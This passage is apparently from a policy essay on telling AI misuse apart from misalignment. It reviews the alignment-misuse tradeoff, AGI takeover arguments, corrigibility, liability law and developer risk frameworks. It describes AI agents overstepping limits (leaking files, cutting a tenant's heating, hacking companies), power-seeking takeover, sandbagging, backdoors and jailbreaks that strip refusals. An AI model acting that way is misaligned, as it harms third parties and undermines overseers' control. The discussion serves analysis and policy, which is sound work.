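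Realistic evidence is scarcer for agents that choose to leak files than for agents that criminals manipulate. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines how agents that operate computers can cause harm after harmless instructions, but focuses on security breaches. It treats the deliberate pursuit of misaligned objectives as rare but catastrophic, and leaves it to future research. Some earlier tests provoked such behaviour in hand-built scenarios, for instance by threatening to shut the model down. The firm would therefore find it hard to judge how much to spend on training the agent's goals.

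On the afternoon of the leak, the firm's security staff should block the email and suspend the agent whether or not the leak is misuse, because both steps help contain it in either case. By the next morning they need to know the cause to decide whether to prevent another leak by dismissing an engineer, screening the firm's incoming documents or asking the developer to retrain the model.

The best safeguards don't always match the label. In the brochure case, the leak is misuse, but most of the useful safeguards are those for an agent that nobody can trust. OpenAI introduces its safeguards against a misaligned model by saying that a model may cause severe harm by itself "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". So someone choosing safeguards has to ask which part of the system they can't trust (the user, the documents or the model) as well as who wanted the harm.

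### The danger of an obedient system

Training the agent to want what its user wants protects the firm from the agent's bad judgement, but it also makes the agent more useful to the dishonest engineer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the same conflict on a catastrophic scale for AGI, which they define as a system superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal, and an aligned one might take it for whoever controls the system.

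The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that aligned AGI would be dangerous. By definition, it tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is", and a few people with a near-monopoly on it could have more power than any existing technology would give them. Even if the first operators were benevolent, power might corrupt them, or worse people might replace them.

Friederich also thinks that the danger from misaligned AGI would mostly pass once developers had learned to align it, whereas the danger from aligned AGI would last as long as people had it. Friederich therefore prefers AGI that works as a constitutional court is supposed to, respecting people's rights without answering to any particular person.

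Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider objections to both halves of the dilemma. Sharadin objects to the idea that a misaligned AGI would seize power, arguing that extreme power may not serve a goal any better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. Whether extreme power is useful also depends on the goal. A system that wants to have fun tonight has little use for it, but one that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more resources.

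Another objection is that training might leave an AGI with many habits suited to particular situations rather than a goal it pursues consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that training could still favour power-seeking habits if they were useful. They concede that a system with limited goals or a collection of habits might be less dangerous, and claim only that the takeover argument is credible, not that it is established.

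The case against aligned AGI depends partly on whom the system is aligned with. A system that serves a small group puts everyone else at risk, but one that serves every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. So it doesn't follow from the meaning of "aligned" alone that alignment makes misuse more likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject Friederich's argument to that extent.

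Alignment can also be partial or temporary. A system might share its owner's current goals but not adopt new ones when the owner does. This would make it harder to use in a long plan for seizing power, though it might become dangerously misaligned later. A system that always adopts its owner's latest goals avoids that misalignment but is much more useful to a would-be dictator. Partial alignment could leave the risk of a takeover almost unchanged while still allowing a single catastrophic act of misuse.

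Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the tradeoff is empirical, not conceptual. Whether a safer model is also easier to misuse depends on how developers make it safer and who can use the same methods.

### What current training methods allow

They therefore look at two families of methods. In the first, called learning from feedback, people or another AI model rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model. Companies usually do this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness helps prevent misuse, but helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to criminals. The researchers who introduced one such method, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it would also make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

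The other family, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same method can also make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

Who can exploit these methods depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone who can send the model messages can try a jailbreak. Retraining it with feedback requires at least a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can do all three. The developer's staff can too, and a government might force them to.

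Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue mainly that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment, since a dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores orders. This is plausible, but they support it mostly by reasoning about how people could use each alignment method, not by measuring how much misuse results. They also examine only a few methods and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Better evidence would come from giving red teams the same model before and after alignment training and comparing how much harm they could do with each version.

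Some methods seem to avoid this conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about robustness, meaning that a model's behaviour stays stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness could block jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. But a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also recommend research on containing AI systems that might be misaligned, which wouldn't require giving anyone finer control over a model's behaviour.

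### Does a model that refuses escape the tradeoff?

Trained refusals show that alignment needn't mean obeying every user, but for now they only partly prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that jailbreaks often exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that removing a refusal takes only a tiny amount of further training.

A future AGI might resist misuse better if doing so were one of its own goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that such a system would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Giving a system less independence lowers the risk from misalignment, but it may raise the risk of misuse, because a system with no goals of its own can't object to how it is used. A goal of resisting misuse would still give incomplete protection if developers had failed to foresee some kinds of misuse or if somebody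 had planted a backdoor. Developers might also produce a system that follows instructions well enough to be useful to criminals but doesn't reliably resist them.

Refusal also takes some control away from users. Suppose an honest engineer at the pump firm discovers that a manager faked the safety tests and asks the agent to send the results to a regulator. If the developer trained the agent never to send confidential files to outsiders, it will refuse, and the engineer will have to find another way. If the agent can decide for itself which disclosures are justified, it may help. But then the firm is relying on the agent's judgement again, as it was when the agent sent the drawings to the factory.

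A fixed refusal gives control to the developer that chose the rule, while a refusal that depends on the model's judgement gives the model some of that control. Neither protects people from a malicious developer that can train the refusal away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that existing models refuse some requests even from their designers, but they consider this protection unstable because it depends on the designers' good will or on somebody controlling the designers.

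Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after finding a fault. But the access that lets a developer correct a system's goals would also let a thief or a dictator replace them. A system that resisted even its designers would be harder for them to misuse but also harder to repair. Developers could try to build a system that accepts corrections only from the right people, but they would then need to decide who those people are and stop anyone else from impersonating them.

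AI systems are also likely to be obedient because most customers don't want an assistant that argues with them, and companies earn more from products that do what customers ask. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make the tradeoff less severe, but it doesn't remove it.

### What the tradeoff requires

We can say that a measure lowers one risk and raises another only if we can tell the two risks apart, so a single label such as Ngo's would hide the tradeoff. This is a good reason to keep the distinction, even though many safeguards address both risks.

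The distinction can also affect how fast a laboratory decides to move. According to *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a post on LessWrong, a laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race to build a powerful defensive AGI. Someone who mainly fears accidents and doubts that anyone can solve alignment quickly will see racing as one of the worst things the laboratory could do. The argument for racing depends on the laboratory's belief that it is responsible, and its competitors may believe the same about themselves.

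Other decisions don't depend on which risk is greater. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that less competition between developers and independent assessments before release would probably reduce both risks. They are less sure about publishing a model's weights. Publication lets more people misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs an aligned version, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few organisations from keeping all the power.

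The tradeoff shows that the distinction can be useful for action, but it gives no reason to think that the categories are exclusive or cover every case. Doctors who prescribe blood thinners must distinguish the risk of bleeding from the risk of a clot to weigh them, but one patient can still suffer both. Similarly, a company can weigh misuse against misalignment even if it can't classify every incident as one or the other.

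Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also compare risks by whether people or AI systems would end up in control, while the definitions of misuse and autonomy risk depend on whether any person intended the harm. The two criteria usually give the same classification when someone uses AGI to seize power. They can give different ones if a dictator gives an aligned AGI so much authority that nobody can take it back, because a person intended the dictatorship but an AI system now runs it.

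## Who is liable when a user and a system both contribute

Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of the heating in a block of flats. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off in one flat, and the tenant is treated in hospital for hypothermia, at a cost of $200,000. In one version, the landlord wanted the tenant to move out and told the agent to turn the heating off. In another, the landlord asked the agent to cut the energy bill by a third, and the agent picked a flat where its sensors had registered little movement.

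The tenant was equally cold in both versions, but one is misuse and the other is an example of autonomy risk. Courts usually start by asking who was careless, whether the product was safe enough and whether somebody's later act should relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, rather than by applying either label. Depending on the answers, the landlord, the developer or both can be liable.

### How two parties can owe for one harm

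Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a comparison. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a simple device that keeps every flat above 15°C, whatever the agent does, costs $60. Without it, one building in a thousand will have an accident like the tenant's, with a loss of $200,000. The expected loss per building is $200,000 / 1,000 = $200, which is more than the price of the device, so a landlord who didn't buy it was careless even without wishing anyone harm. Courts rarely have exact numbers, but they make roughly this comparison.

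A product defect claim is about the product rather than anyone's conduct. The defect may be a manufacturing error in a single copy, an unsafe design, or the lack of a necessary warning. For a manufacturing error, the maker is usually strictly liable, meaning it has to pay even if it was careful. Design claims are closer to negligence, because American courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI systems, uses this test in the text reproduced on congress.wiki.

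Makers also have to plan for foreseeable misuse. In a case a US appeals court decided in 1980, a drunk driver took a Mercury Cougar to over 100 miles an hour on tyres that were safe only up to about 85. The tread came off one tyre, and the crash killed the driver and injured a passenger. The court held Ford, the car's maker, liable for failing to warn buyers about the tyres. Ford had sold the Cougar as a sporty car that appealed to young drivers, some of whom were bound to drive it too fast.

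A maker or a careless person can sometimes escape liability by pointing to a superseding cause, a later act so unexpected or independent that courts don't trace the harm back past it. If a locksmith leaves a customer's front door open and a burglar walks in, the burglary doesn't excuse the locksmith, because burglary is what makes an open door dangerous. If the burglar then poisons the customer's dog out of spite, a court might well decide that the locksmith need not pay for the dog.

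A crime is not always a superseding cause. If the developer of the heating agent could have foreseen that some landlords would use it to drive tenants out, the developer may still be liable despite the landlord's malice.

When both parties are liable, a jury can divide the fault. Suppose it assigns 80% to the landlord and 20% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $200,000 from either of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the other's share. If the landlord is bankrupt, the developer pays $200,000 instead of $40,000. Under several liability, the developer would pay only its $40,000 and the tenant would lose the rest. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as hospital bills, and several liability to pain and suffering.

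The percentages are a judgement about fault and do not measure what caused the harm. The harm may have required both the person and the tool, as the extra frauds in the earlier example did.

### Gun makers and the limits of sharing

Legislators can decide that a maker should not share liability with a criminal user. After American cities and shooting victims sued gun makers, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

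The Act has exceptions, including one that lets a victim sue over a design defect that caused injury while someone was using the gun in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. But if somebody fired it in a deliberate criminal act, that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the injury. ("Proximate cause" means a cause close enough to the harm to create liability.) Under ordinary law, a court would decide whether the crime was a superseding cause, but this clause settles the question in advance.

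Another exception to the immunity covers makers that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued seven American gun makers in 2021. It alleged that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that aiding and abetting a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had described makers who were indifferent to what some dealers did, and had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted.

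The decision makes it harder to treat AI developers as accomplices, but it doesn't give them the gun makers' immunity, because no comparable federal statute protects them. A developer that knows some of its customers commit fraud, but not which ones, probably has not aided and abetted them. It could still be negligent, because negligence doesn't require wanting the crime to succeed.

If Congress copied the gun statute for AI, the distinction between misuse and autonomy would matter a great deal to developers. A developer could avoid most claims by showing that the landlord had ordered the agent to turn off the heating, but would face the ordinary liability rules if the agent had chosen to do so itself.

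### Europe and California

European legislators have moved towards sharing more of the responsibility between users and providers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

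Misuse in this sense doesn't require intent to harm. A tired nurse who uses a diagnostic system for the wrong kind of scan is misusing it. Misuse can even occur without a person directly involved, if another AI system supplies the unsuitable input. The definition therefore covers some harms that most AI safety researchers would classify as autonomy risk or mistakes. In practice, a provider has to anticipate what could happen, whoever or whatever causes it.

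The AI Act regulates products but does not itself compensate victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, offers them more help. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, including in reasonably foreseeable use. Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

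Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. The victim can still recover the same amount from the maker of a defective system, and the maker may pursue the criminal afterwards. But the victim's own fault can reduce the payment, sometimes to nothing.

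Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it would have been little help to the 200 companies that lost data to the extortionists' agents. It also applies to manufacturers and other product suppliers, not ordinary users. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault against users as well as developers. What a careless user owes still depends on national negligence laws.

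A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". So neither the developer of the heating agent nor the landlord can escape liability by showing that the agent chose the flat on its own.

But AB 316 doesn't make either of them liable. The tenant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. Defendants keep their other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can therefore argue that the landlord misused the agent in a way nobody could have expected. This gives developers in California a reason to describe a harm as misuse in court, even if their engineers think the model's choices deserve most of the attention.

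### Proposals in the United States

Elsewhere in the country, the law is less clear. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. There are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be.

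Several bills would partly settle who is liable. One, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley would hold companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Since one incident can involve both, the bill wouldn't force a court to choose between the company and the user.

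Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them over harm their agents cause, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a broader safety bill from three members of the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of the three members, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,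 Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

A court applying such a rule would need to know whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the rule covers the case in which the landlord ordered the heating off, because the developer never wanted its agent to freeze anyone. If it is the user's, the landlord's order excludes that case, and the rule covers only the version in which the agent picked the flat. Shah and colleagues' definitions of misuse and misalignment raised the same difficulty, but here it could decide whether a tenant receives $200,000 from the developer.

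The vocabulary of these debates is unsettled. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators as wanting liability for "the misuse of these systems" and gives attacks by rogue AI agents as an example. Most safety researchers use "misuse" to mean the opposite of such attacks.

### "Defect" and "misuse" in the chatbot cases

The best-known American lawsuits over AI systems concern chatbots and young people who died by suicide. In these cases the user and the victim are the same person, so "misuse" means using the product in a way the company prohibited or says it could not have expected, rather than using it against somebody else.

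In 2024, after her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to AI characters, in federal court in Florida. She argued that the service was a defective product, partly because of how its characters imitated human relationships and because the company did too little to check users' ages. The defendants argued that the conversations were speech protected by the US Constitution.

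In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the service as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. This makes it easier to sue over a missing age check than over a sentence a character wrote, though the two may be hard to separate if the company designed the character to write that way. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

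Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it fostered dependence and encouraged Adam when it should have ended the conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI was negligent and failed to give adequate warnings.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and argued that misuse, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use, had contributed to any harm. It pointed to its terms of use, which require teenagers to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had designed it to work.

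The two sides could agree on every message in the record and still disagree about whether the failure was a defect or misuse. The family considers a long conversation with a distressed teenager a normal use that a safe product should handle, so they call the failure a defect. OpenAI considers some of the same conduct misuse because it breaks the company's rules. Those rules don't settle whether the conduct was foreseeable, and if anything, a rule against a particular use suggests that the company had thought of it.

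A lawsuit filed in November 2026 avoids dividing responsibility between user and system. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and that their complaint accuses the industry of treating "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

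The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026) also reports their allegation that the companies' systems spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

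The nonprofits' complaint covers both misuse and loss of control. Because they want a court order rather than damages, they don't have to name a user who did wrong or say how much of a particular harm was the developer's fault. But a judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry on such general grounds, and the law they are suing under normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. A day after the nonprofits sued, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

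### When nobody meant it and nobody could predict it

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI agents than the law of negligence or defects, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be convicted of.

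The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a similar problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. He assumes that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings may follow rules that its makers did not write and could not have predicted. If neither its makers nor its operators have enough control, we must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

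Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the machine might sometimes choose the wrong targets, or if it had learned to choose them after they had finished building it. It would also be unfair to blame the officer who sent it, if it really picks its own targets. Blaming the machine makes little sense, because nothing we could do to it would count as punishment. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for such deaths, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

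Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reply by comparing autonomous weapons with other engineering. Society decides how often it will tolerate a bridge or an engine failing. If a system fails more often than that, whoever designed, approved or used it is to blame. If it meets the standard and still fails, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that is true of many accidents and isn't a reason to stop building bridges. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. John Danaher (2022) argues that a gap in responsibility may even be welcome when a decision is so tragic that anyone who made it would carry heavy guilt.

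Simpson and Müller's answer seems the best of these for civilian AI, but it needs a standard that society has agreed on, and there isn't yet one for how often an AI agent may break into the wrong company. Champagne and Tonkens provide someone to answer for the harm but don't show that this person deserves the blame. That may be enough for compensation, since employers pay for the careless acts of their staff, and people who keep tigers pay for the harm the tigers do, even if the employer or keeper did nothing wrong. A gap in moral responsibility therefore needn't leave the victim without compensation.

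### Judging AI systems without looking for intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin observe that many legal rules depend on what a person intended, and in their view AI systems have no intentions. If those rules stayed as they are, people could avoid liability by having an AI system do what they would otherwise have asked a person to do.

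One proposal is that the law should either attribute intentions to AI systems based on what they do, or hold them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. An objective standard compares conduct with what the situation required, regardless of anyone's state of mind. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI system, rather than the system itself, would be held responsible for what it does, much as a business is held responsible for what its staff do.

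Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or seriously doubted it. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for the politician may not know or doubt anything. They would ask instead whether the company behind the chatbot had taken reasonable steps to reduce such falsehoods.

The idea works well for the heating. If a human caretaker had turned off a tenant's radiators in January to save money, the landlord would normally have to pay for the caretaker's carelessness. Replacing the caretaker with an AI agent shouldn't reduce the landlord's liability. A court could reach this result without deciding whether the agent had a goal or knew that the flat was cold, which is a considerable advantage because philosophers are far from agreeing on such questions.

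It is less clear what a court should compare the agent with. Suppose the agent runs the heating in 10,000 buildings and fewer tenants fall ill than did under human caretakers, but it occasionally turns off a radiator that any caretaker would have left on. If the court applies the standard to that single decision, the affected tenant wins, because no sensible person would have made it. If the court applies the standard to the system as a whole, the tenant may lose, because the agent is safer than the people it replaced. A court using the objective standard would also have to decide how to divide the cost between the developer and the landlord.

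### Should users or developers pay?

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. This principle helps because each side can claim that the other is better placed to avoid the accident.

The case for placing liability mainly on users is strongest when they know things that the developer can't. The landlord knows that the flat is occupied and what the order is for, while the developer may see only a command to change a temperature. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about phishing emails, which often look like ordinary ones. A developer that had to pay for every crime might refuse many honest requests, keep its models from small customers or watch everyone's work closely. It could do none of these if it had published the model's weights. If developers always paid, users would also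 have less reason to be careful.

The Illinois bill *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would protect developers from liability for certain very large harms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports. A negligent developer that had published these reports could therefore still avoid liability.

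The first argument for placing liability on developers is that a developer can fix a dangerous tendency once for all its customers, whereas each landlord would have to discover it separately, and most landlords can't inspect a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two model state bills based on this argument. One would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. The other would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms, so victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The institute also says that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test the models.

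Developers are also more likely to be able to pay, although a large enough disaster could exceed any company's assets. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then have to seek the money from the developer. The bill's text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer to include someone who uses an AI system for their own personal or commercial purposes, so it would cover the landlord.

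Some supporters of developer liability don't want more regulation. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. His position depends on existing law holding developers liable, which Weil and Ohm doubt it does in the case of hacking.

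Neither side has a good reason to want one party to bear all the liability. A landlord who orders an agent to freeze a tenant should pay, but if the developer were not liable too, it would have no reason to add a minimum temperature, which costs almost nothing. Holding only the user liable makes more sense when the developer could have done nothing reasonable to prevent the harm, for example because the landlord had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards.

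### One cold flat under five rules

We can now apply different rules to the two versions of the heating story. In the table, we leave out the tenant's own conduct and assume that a landlord who gave the order remains liable under ordinary law, regardless of what the developer owes.

| Rule | The landlord ordered it | The agent chose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only a person who intended the harm pays** | The landlord | Nobody |
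| **Product defect** | The landlord, and the developer if a reasonable safer design would have prevented the harm | The developer, if a reasonable safer design would have prevented the harm |
| **Strict liability for actions the user did not intend** | The landlord | The developer |
| **Strict liability for all harm the agent causes** | The landlord and the developer | The developer |
| **Immunity like the gun makers'** | The landlord | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |

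The label matters most under the rule about intention, where the tenant gets nothing if the agent made the choice. It also determines whether the developer pays under strict liability for unintended actions, and whether an immunity for criminal misuse protects the developer. Under strict liability for all harm, the developer owes the tenant in both versions, and the label affects only whether the landlord does too.

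Under the defect rule, the result depends on which safer design the tenant's lawyers propose. They could argue that the agent should have asked the landlord for confirmation before turning off the heating in a flat. That would probably have prevented the accident in the version where the agent picked the flat, but in the other version the malicious landlord would have said yes. They could instead argue that the agent should never let an occupied flat fall below 15°C. That design would have protected the tenant in both versions, and the court wouldn't need to know what the landlord had typed.

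The table omits negligence, which could add the landlord to the second column. A landlord who gave the agent control of the heating without the $60 device was careless, even if the agent chose the flat. The developer might also have been careless in selling an agent for this purpose without testing how it saved energy in winter.

The tenant may not know whether the landlord gave the order or the agent acted on its own. The tenant doesn't have the landlord's instructions or the agent's records, and a landlord who gave the order has a strong incentive to blame the agent. The EU Directive allows a court to order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. Without such a power, a tenant who should win under a rule that distinguishes misuse from autonomy could lose for lack of evidence.

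Insurance can also affect how much the tenant collects. A landlord's policy will often cover carelessness, but California law forbids insurers from paying for losses that the policyholder caused wilfully. If the landlord gave the order and has little money, the tenant may win the case and collect almost nothing. A claim against the developer is therefore most useful to the tenant when the landlord is most to blame.

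## Which risks companies and regulators put first

Companies and regulators have to decide in advance which harms to test for and which safeguards to pay for, usually without knowing who or what might cause those harms. A court, by contrast, can ask who contributed to a harm after it has happened. Some companies and regulators separate misuse from autonomy when they list risks, and others largely ignore the distinction.

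### Six lists of risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) sets rules for publishing reports on the risks of the company's models and having outsiders review them. The August 2026 report covers misalignment, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic files misalignment under autonomy, but that chapter also assesses "deliberately engineered misalignment", such as a secretly loyal model, which is a case of misuse.

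OpenAI organises its Preparedness Framework by what a model can do. The April 2025 version tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A separate list covers capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track, including a model's ability to work alone for long periods, copy itself without help, undermine safeguards and sandbag (deliberately underperform). OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

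Google DeepMind stays closest to the usual division. In the 2025 version of its framework, the company distinguished misuse, misalignment and machine learning R&D. It published the successor, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. A plausible reason for the merger is that an AI system that does much of a laboratory's research has many chances to sabotage it.

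Governments have produced lists too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

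California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) quotes the legislature's concern about risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, also sorts risks by cause. Inside Privacy summarises its categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (broader harms to society from widespread use). IISD, a think tank, reports that the systemic risks include effects on jobs and on "human autonomy", which here means people's ability to make their own decisions rather than the autonomy of a machine.

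The table sorts the risks, as each document describes them, by whether they require someone who wants to do harm.

| Document | Needs a malicious person | Doesn't need one | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's risk report** | Chemical and biological weapons; deliberately engineered misalignment | Other misalignment | Automated R&D |
| **OpenAI's framework** | Most biological and chemical threats | None of the tracked areas | Cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
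| **Google DeepMind's framework** | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as forms of misuse | Misalignment | Machine learning R&D |
| **EU Code** | None | Loss of control | Weapons and dangerous materials; cyber offence; manipulation |
| **SB 53** | Expert help with a weapon of mass destruction | A model evading control | Cyberattacks and certain crimes without meaningful human oversight |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks | Unreliable systems; loss of control; effects on jobs and human autonomy | None |

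Cyberattacks appear in different columns because the risks are sorted in different ways. If cyberattacks are listed under malicious use, a break-in by a misaligned agent needs another category. OpenAI avoids this problem by tracking the ability to hack, whoever directs it. The international report came out in February 2026, months before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies.

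The Code's entry on weapons covers "attacks or accidents", so it would include a virus release by a careless laboratory that followed a model's bad advice, even if nobody there was malicious.

A risk can also shift from misuse to autonomy as models improve. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology concerns a model that helps a novice make a known biological threat, which the novice presumably intends to do. Its higher threshold includes a model that could carry out the whole laboratory process without human intervention. Such a model, if misaligned, might be able to make a weapon that no one had asked for.

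### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

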